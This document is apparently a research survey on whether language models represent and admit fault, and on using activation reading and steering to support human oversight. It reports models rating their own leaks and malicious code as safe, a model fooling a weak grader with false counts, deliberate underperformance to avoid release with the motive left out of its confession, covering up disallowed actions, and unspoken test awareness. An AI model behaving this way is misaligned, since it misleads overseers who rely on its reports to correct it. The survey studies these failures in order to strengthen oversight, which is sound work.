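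This limits what we can infer about self-blame from activity in the guilt vector. Suppose the activity rises while Claude apologises for deleting a file. The cause could be Claude's part in the deletion, the user's remorse about having no backup, or the tone expected in an apology. Self-blame requires the guilt to be the model's own and to concern something the model did, but the vector doesn't show whose guilt it is or what it is about. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model could still track a particular character's emotions by using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Anyone looking for self-blame would need to study that process as well as the strength of the vector.

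*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the same study also found representations that distinguish the current speaker's emotion from the other person's. These would separate Claude's guilt from the user's during Claude's turn. But the current speaker changes with every turn, and the representations of that speaker's emotion overlap with those from third-person stories, so they may represent Claude much as they would any speaking character.

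*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotion concepts at all. It repeats the decoding part of the method with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify emotions in stories on new topics, even when the stories avoided naming the emotion, because a story about desperation contains many words that often occur near "desperate". The original stories were not public, so the paper tests the method and not Claude itself. Its result weakens the evidence from decoding but not the evidence from steering, and the response to a dangerous dose would be hard to explain with static word vectors.

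Tak and colleagues came closer to linking guilt with responsibility. They found that perceived self-agency can distinguish guilt from sadness in the person a text describes. A better test of self-blame would study emotion and agency together in the model's own case. For example, the same file could go missing through Claude's mistake in one conversation and the user's in another, and researchers could compare the guilt readings at the start of equally apologetic replies.

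### Leniency towards one's own work

The models in the retraction study could often recognise a mistake in a separate conversation but not while answering. Much larger models show a similar gap when they rate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. In the neutral condition, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it or in the next turn.

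Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made them five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. In a simulation where an assistant leaks confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral condition and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own.

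GPT-5's leniency toward its own code raised its ratings of faulty code more than its ratings of good code, so the ratings separated the two less well. Khullar and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a random example that passed its tests was rated above a random one that failed. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own code in the neutral condition, but 0.89 when it rated the code in the reply that produced it and 0.92 in the next turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the code was presented as Claude's own.

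Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The bias depended instead on the position of the code in the conversation and, in most settings, on whether the model had really written it. This suggests that the bias doesn't come from the model reasoning that it should defend its own work. The model may instead be continuing a conversation in which the assistant has just offered the code as a solution, or responding to text that is unusually predictable to it. Letting models reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

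The ratings concern how good or risky an act is, so they don't directly measure any part of an apology, but they do affect whether a model has anything to apologise for. A next experiment could compare readings from Yang and Jia's belief probe for the same code in a user's message and in the model's own turn. If the reading were higher in the model's turn, lenient ratings and missing retractions might share a cause.

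### Dividing blame with users and other agents

People often blame circumstances for their own failures but blame other people for theirs, a tendency called actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used 200 accounts of failed tasks, which GPT-5.1 had written so that the cause of failure was ambiguous. For example, a translation might have failed because the agent was too literal or because the instructions were vague. Each model judged every account twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent or something external.

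The table shows the results for four of the six models, out of 100 accounts of each kind.

| Model | With a human: blames the agent in both roles | With a human: blames the agent only as reviewer | With another AI: blames the agent in both roles | With another AI: blames the agent only as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 5 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 22 | 33 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 13 | 31 | 31 |
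| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 29 | 32 | 29 |

All four models sometimes excused themselves for something they blamed on the agent when they were reviewers. But GPT-5.1 almost always blamed the agent when the other candidate for blame was a human user, and less than half the time when it was another AI system. It did this even as an outside reviewer, so a habit of polite apology doesn't fully explain the difference. Developers may have trained models not to blame users, or the accounts may not be as evenly balanced as intended. All six models blamed the agent more often in the accounts with a human, which fits either explanation.

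The forced choice is about cause, so it comes closest to measuring whether a model accepts that it caused a failure. But in ambiguous cases, there is no known answer to check the model's choice against. Li and colleagues therefore also used question-answering tasks where the cause was known. If an earlier search had missed the necessary evidence, the failure was external; otherwise, the answering model was at fault. On financial questions, three larger models identified the right category in 43% to 55% of cases. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 71% after training to argue from both roles and then decide based on the evidence.

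An agent can also appear to excuse itself because of its position in a chain of work. If it receives faulty material, it has good reason to look upstream for the source, whoever owns the previous step. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents traced a fault through a series of companies. With six companies, GPT agents found the source in 6.1% of cases when it lay in their own company and 37.2% when it lay in another, but this difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for how far the agent was from the fault. Even in a chain with only one company, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the fault entered.

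An even split of credit and blame can be misleading too. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had pairs make decisions together and then say how much of the result was due to each partner. Models showed a smaller gap than people did between the credit they took for good results and the blame they took for bad ones. But the models chose the exact midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may have been avoiding the question more than judging fairly.

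A model can also treat a user's mistake as its own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents tasks that came with misleading advice. The agents often followed it, and phrases such as "I think" became more than twice as common in their reasoning. These phrases sometimes introduced the user's suggestion as the agent's own idea. This measures wording rather than blame, but anyone who later read only the agent's reasoning would conclude that the mistake was the agent's, and the agent might reach the same conclusion.

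### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to report its own failings in a separate message. The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives an instruction to write a confession that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the original answer.

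In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's actual length, and then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. It accepted fault without expressing regret or politeness. The confession describes a failed attempt, but not whether the model could have counted properly.

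OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. It would be 4.4% if the model broke instructions in 44% of cases and failed to confess in a tenth of those, or if it broke them in 8.8% of cases and failed to confess in half.

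Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that incentives give reason to expect honest confessions. They imagine a hard programming task in which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training will favour the trick. If the model denies the trick in its confession, the denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, so an honest confession could convince the grader more often, and training will then favour honesty.

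An experiment with a weak grader fits this argument. The grader was bad at counting words, and during training the model learned to fool it with false counts. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over the same period, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker where a fault is hard to demonstrate. Checking a claim that nothing went wrong is as hard for a grader as checking the original answer. If a denial convinces the grader 95% of the time and an honest admission 90%, training will favour the denial. Confessing will therefore work best for obvious cheating and less well for subtle faults that a human reviewer would also miss.

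Most confessions that failed did so because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a mistake that it hasn't detected. Similarly, in the retraction results, the models didn't retract answers that they represented as correct.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training mostly replaced expressions of doubt with clear admissions. The exception was a test that gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, because scoring above a limit would stop its developers from releasing it. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. These confessions omit the model's intention, which an observer would need to know before assigning blame.

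### Confessing to things that never happened

A model that readily admits faults may also admit faults it doesn't have. When OpenAI's model had not misbehaved, it usually said so or didn't mention the behaviour, even before confession training.

Introspection adapters are less accurate when someone else writes the start of the model's answer. Shenoy and colleagues (2026) developed these small additions to a model's weights, which make it describe unusual habits it learned in training, such as turning every conversation towards one topic. Their adapter correctly described the habit in 50 of 56 models not used to train it. Later tests on Llama 3.3 70B supplied the opening words of the answer. When the opening was misleading, models with an implanted habit almost always described the wrong one. Even with a neutral opening, the original model described a habit as its own, although none had been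 implanted.

The original model also made such false claims without the adapter, so the most likely cause is the prefill, since a model tends to complete a confession that has already been started. In the tests, steering the model towards the role of a spy, with no adapter, also made it report real habits about as well as the adapter did. How much a model confesses may therefore depend on the character it is playing as well as on what it can detect about itself.

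These habits are harmless, so confessing to one isn't accepting blame. But the result matters for any investigation that asks a model what it did wrong, because an admission is weak evidence of a mistake if the question presupposes one or a template begins the answer with "I made a mistake when". Asking the same question about conversations that went well would show how often the model admits to mistakes it didn't make.

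### Whether a machine's apology means anything

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is empty however well the chatbot words it. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of 12 features of the weightiest kind of apology. In such an apology, the person accepts responsibility and has the standing to do so, names the principle they broke, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to not doing it again. Smith treats the list as an ideal, not a minimum, so chatbots' failure to meet it doesn't prove that they can't apologise at all. Magnus and colleagues give three further arguments.

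One argument is that saying "I apologise" performs an act, as an umpire's call does, and that this act requires first-person attitudes. A chatbot produces the word "I" because its training text was full of it. On this view, that doesn't give the chatbot first-person attitudes, just as someone who hears another person say "I am angry" learns that the speaker is angry but doesn't become angry by repeating the words.

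They also argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry wouldn't be useful, because it directs attention only to an imaginary fact about the chatbot. Treating a chatbot's statements as assertions, by contrast, is a harmless fiction that directs attention to something real, like using Orion's belt to find a star.

The moral argument is that an apology repairs a relationship between two parties who can hold each other to account. Many chatbots retain no memory between conversations, so they can't keep a promise to do better. They also apologise in response to almost any complaint, justified or not. A person who did that would be trying to smooth things over, which a chatbot has no desire to do.

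Magnus and colleagues concede that users could learn something about the world from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more for serious mistakes than for trivial ones and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. The pretence would then be useful, like the pretence that some of Orion's stars form a belt. The best reply starts from this concession, because the retraction results suggest that some admissions are already informative in this way. When Llama 3.1 8B took back an answer to a Wikidata question, the answer was wrong nine times out of ten, so a user would have been right to take notice. The signal that drives these retractions is also some evidence against the claim that chatbots have no beliefs, although it concerns facts about politicians and not the first-person attitudes that the argument about language requires.

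The reply holds for only some parts of an apology. "My answer was wrong, and the correct date was in your first message" makes claims about cause and control that are true or false whether or not the chatbot feels anything. But nothing in the evidence on guilt shows that a model's expressions of regret describe a state of its own. The objection is therefore stronger against the sympathetic language that chatbots produce most easily than against a plain statement of what went wrong.

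The reply also doesn't give Copilot the authority to put things right. Copilot can correct an answer, but only the company that runs it can refund $130 or decide to change how the chatbot works. Magnus and colleagues argue that designers should make clear to users who is responsible when a chatbot fails.

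## Whether steering these representations would help human oversight

When an AI agent's task goes wrong, the people supervising it want to know whose mistake it was and how to prevent another. Representations of responsibility inside the model might help them in three ways:

- *Reading*: a monitor checks the model's activations for signs that it has made a mistake it hasn't reported.
- *Steering towards admission*: supervisors add a vector that makes the model readier to accept fault.
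- *Adjusting initiative*: supervisors add a vector that changes how readily the model acts without permission.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these works with representations of responsibility in a deployed system. The closest evidence comes from experiments on honesty, on agents' willingness to act alone, and on models that recover from steering.

### Reading faults that a model doesn't report

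Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's records, restores most of them from an old backup and reports that the job is done. The report gives no reason for concern, but if the agent's activations contain a usable signal of the mistake, a monitor could flag the conversation and a person could check the logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things that monitoring should catch, but warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

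Developers have more reason to look at activations now that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Two of the attribution dimensions, intention and foreknowledge, are close to what investigators need to know.

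Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey says monitoring activations is not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, it can catch some problems that people would miss by reading only what the model writes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translation method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a vector of activations into a short description, the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this.

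A description in words could help trace fault because it can name the agent who made a mistake, which a single probe score can't. But it could also be fluent and wrong, since the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. The paired conversations about a missing file, suggested above for the guilt vector, would also show how often a description names the right culprit.

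No method of reading activations can reveal a mistake that the model doesn't represent. The retraction experiments suggest that such mistakes are common, because models often represented their wrong answers as correct while giving them. Reading activations would therefore help more with concealed faults than with honest errors.

### Why more admissions are not better evidence

Models rarely volunteer their mistakes, so it is tempting to steer them towards admitting more. But an admission is evidence of fault only if the model is more likely to make it when it is at fault than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

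likelihood ratio = P(admits | at fault) / P(admits | not at fault)

In a hypothetical example, a model without steering admits fault in 40% of the cases where it is at fault and 5% of those where it isn't. Steering raises these figures to 80% and 40%. The model now admits twice as many of its real faults, but each admission is weaker evidence of fault, because the likelihood ratio has fallen from 8 to 2.

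The table applies these rates to 1,000 failed tasks, of which 200 were the model's fault.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| True admissions | 80 | 160 |
| False admissions | 40 | 320 |
| Share of admissions that are true | 67% | 33% |
| Faults not admitted | 120 | 40 |

Steering reduces how often a supervisor is right to believe an admission, from two times out of three to one time out of three.

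The steered model could still be useful for screening, because it is at fault in 8% of the cases where it admits nothing, compared with 14% before steering. If the original admissions all remain, steering adds 360 new ones, of which 80 are true. Checking 360 randomly chosen cases where the model originally admitted nothing would find about 49 faults, so the new admissions are a little better than random checks. They might be worth checking if someone can settle each case by glancing at a log, but probably not if each one takes an expert a day.

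The likelihood ratio would fall even if steering multiplied the odds of admitting fault by the same factor whether or not the model was at fault. Raising true admissions from 40% to 80% multiplies their odds by 6. If the odds of a false admission also rose sixfold, false admissions would go from 5% to 24% and the ratio would drop from 8 to about 3.3. To keep the ratio at 8, steering could raise false admissions only to 10%, so it would have to increase the odds of admission much more when the model was at fault.

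Yang and Jia's steering experiment suggests that it is hard to make a model admit its mistakes without also making it retract correct answers. In one test, half of the answers that the steered model retracted were correct. Someone testing a vector for admitting fault should also measure false admissions, both on tasks that went well and on failures caused by a user or another system.

### What honesty steering has achieved

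Steering towards honesty is more promising than steering towards guilt, because an honest model should admit only the faults it has. In 2026, researchers tried it on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in the responsibility experiments. They collected the model's answers to 50 prompts under two sets of instructions, one honest and one malicious, and trained a classifier to separate the resulting activations. The classifier gave them a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

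They compared three ways of using the direction. The usual method adds the same vector at every token. The other two leave a token alone if its activations are already on the honest side of a boundary. Otherwise, one method moves them to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary. A full reflection moves activations that are 3 units on the wrong side by 6 units, to 3 units on the honest side, while activations 0.1 units on the wrong side move only 0.2 units.

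In one test, the researchers instructed the model to lie about facts it can otherwise state correctly. They also had a judge compare the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests. If the judge preferred the steered model's answers 50% of the time, that would mean steering had done no harm.

| Method | Honest when told to lie | Preferred to the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | |
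| Same vector at every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Move to a fixed target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5% | about 42% |

Moving activations to a fixed target produced the most honesty but severely damaged ordinary answers. Many harmless tokens were near the boundary between honest and dishonest activations or on the dishonest side, and this method moved them a long way for no benefit. Reflection barely moved the tokens near the boundary, so it kept most of the model's usefulness, but honesty was about 6 points lower. The damage also depends on the model, as the fixed target did little harm to Qwen3.6-27B.

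The same direction helped with audits. An AI investigator identified a habit that a model had learned in training and would not confess to 42% to 44% of the time without steering, and 83% to 91% of the time with the honesty vector. This is close to what a supervisor looking for unreported faults would want, and a specific habit is harder to guess by luck than the mere fact that something is wrong. However, these figures come only from models that had something to hide. Audits also need to test models with no hidden habit, because steering could produce false confessions like those in the introspection adapter tests.

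Another example comes from Among Us, a party game in which secret impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates, to win. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty by moving their activations to the fixed target, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. This result is evidence about how steering affects guilty players, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how it affects innocent ones. Steering the crewmates as well and counting how many confess to being impostors would measure that.

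Honesty also can't replace accurate judgment, since a model that wrongly thinks the user deleted a file will honestly blame the user.

### Changing how readily a model acts alone

A vector that changes how often an agent asks permission is not evidence of a representation of responsibility. It may only change the agent's disposition to act alone, which affects what the agent will do next. A judgment about responsibility is about a particular agent and event, such as whether the platoon leader knew about the workers. The disposition and the ability to make such judgments can vary independently. For example, an agent that always asks before deleting anything may be very bad at working out who deleted yesterday's file.

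Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to adjust five such dispositions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. The model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. For each disposition, Yap trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features, converted the probe's weights into a vector and used that vector to steer the model through 50 tasks. The model could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help.

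Steering with the autonomy vector at strength 2 reduced the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increased the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The share of the model's tool calls that ran code rose from zero to 48%. At strength 5, the model made no tool calls.

All five vectors made the model ask the user fewer questions, whichever trait they were meant to change. Yap concludes that they mainly shift a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. The evidence for this is good for three vectors but weaker for persistence and risk-taking. A task counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing also counted. The persistence and risk-taking vectors reduced questions without significantly increasing other tool calls, which looks more like disruption than independence.

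Adding the deference vector made the model consult the user less, which shows that a vector's name can be a poor guide to its effect. Yap's prompts had defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, and a model can do all of these without asking any questions. A developer who trusted the name and added this vector as a safeguard would have made the agent less likely to check with anyone.

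Yap's results also bear on Yu and colleagues' efforts to edit one attribution dimension at a time. Yap's vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity of at most 0.086) but changed behaviour in similar ways. Most of them applied to different layers, which makes the comparison less exact. Separate directions for intention and obligation could likewise have the same effect on an agent's behaviour, which only behavioural tests would reveal.

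An accurate probe did not guarantee a useful steering vector. The risk-taking and tool-use probes used the same layer, and each explained about 79% of the variation in its labels. But the tool-use vector made the model act more, while the risk-taking vector mostly suppressed its activity.

Steering the model only while it read the prompt had an effect, but steering it only while it generated text had no detectable effect. If other models also determine whether to ask while reading the prompt, a safeguard that starts once an agent is acting may be too late. Yap studied only this model, whose layers differ from those of a standard transformer, so this difference in timing could be specific to it.

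Nobody has tested whether editing the attribution dimensions would change how readily a model acts, and the effect could go either way. A stronger sense of obligation might make an agent check before it deletes a file, but it might also make the agent override its user to prevent harm. Controllability would be useful for working out which agent could have stopped a failure, but edits to that dimension were the least reliable.

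### When a model corrects itself under steering

Some models partly undo the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

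The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% in four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any recovery a model doesn't mention.

Most of the restarts can be explained more simply by the model reading its own irrelevant text than by it detecting the interference in its activations. An unsteered copy given the same off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered copy did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The model's output after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an equally long on-topic passage and 8.7 for text with no such passage before it.

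A resistance rate of 3.8% would not prevent supervisors from using steering, and the honesty vector worked well in the same model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards honesty or admissions of fault. A false admission may be harder for a model to correct than a paragraph about body positions, because "I deleted the file" is a relevant answer to a question about a missing file. If a steered model took back an admission, a supervisor would have to decide which version to believe.

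### Prompting, fine-tuning or steering

Supervisors can often get an effect similar to steering more simply, by prompting the model. A prompt needs no access to activations, so it works on models available only through an online service, and anyone reviewing the conversation can see what the supervisor asked. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of responses with successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Like steering, a prompt can distort the evidence, particularly if its wording implies that the model made a mistake.

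Fine-tuning can reward accuracy directly, as OpenAI's confession training does. Training a model to imitate admissions is weaker. After McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it tried to correct itself more often under steering, but its attempts succeeded at a similar rate. The researchers tried only one training recipe, and training the model while steering it might work better.

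Prompting and fine-tuning beat activation steering in earlier general evaluations. The honesty researchers attribute much of this to poorly chosen examples and layers, and their own steering results are considerably better. But the best layer was about a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, so researchers have to search for the best layer in each new model. Yap also found that each vector has its own range of useful strengths.

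Steering is most attractive in audits, where developers have access to the activations, time to adjust the settings and reason to distrust what a model says when asked. An honesty vector from the original Llama still worked after fine-tuning had made the model less honest, so auditors might be able to use a vector from a version they trust on a later one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda points to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

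For everyday supervision, asking the model a neutral question, and training it to report honestly where developers can check the facts, is a better starting point than steering. Nobody has compared the three approaches on admissions of fault. A fair comparison would measure how many true and false admissions each approach produces and any loss of ordinary ability.

### Weaker deference and misplaced blame

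A vector that makes an agent more cautious can usually make it less cautious when reversed. Yap warns that steering an agent to be more productive could also stop it from deferring when it should. To steer a model, an outsider would need access to its activations while it runs, which limits deliberate misuse of closed systems. But a company could make its own agent less cautious by accident. It might steer the agent to stop asking trivial questions and find that it has also stopped asking before it runs code.

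Steering a model towards self-blame can also hide the real cause of a failure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model deletes a folder because the user said it held only duplicates, and that the company had also removed the step that asks for confirmation. A steered agent might take all the blame for the loss. Investigators who accept this may retrain the agent without restoring the confirmation step. They could easily make this mistake, because everyone else involved has a reason to welcome the agent's answer. GPT-5.1 already blamed the agent in nearly all of the ambiguous failures that involved a human user, and steering could push a model further in that direction.

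Steering can also misplace blame between AI systems. If a planning agent issues a faulty specification and a steered programming agent takes the blame, engineers will correct the wrong agent. Like prefills, steering can distort a safety evaluation, because the developers will release the model without the steering vector that produced its careful answers.

Investigators could reduce these risks by getting an account from the unsteered model first and treating anything the steered model adds as a lead to check. They should also test the steering vector on past failures that they have already traced to a user, a company's design or another agent. If the steered model also accepts blame for those failures, its admissions do not help identify who was at fault.
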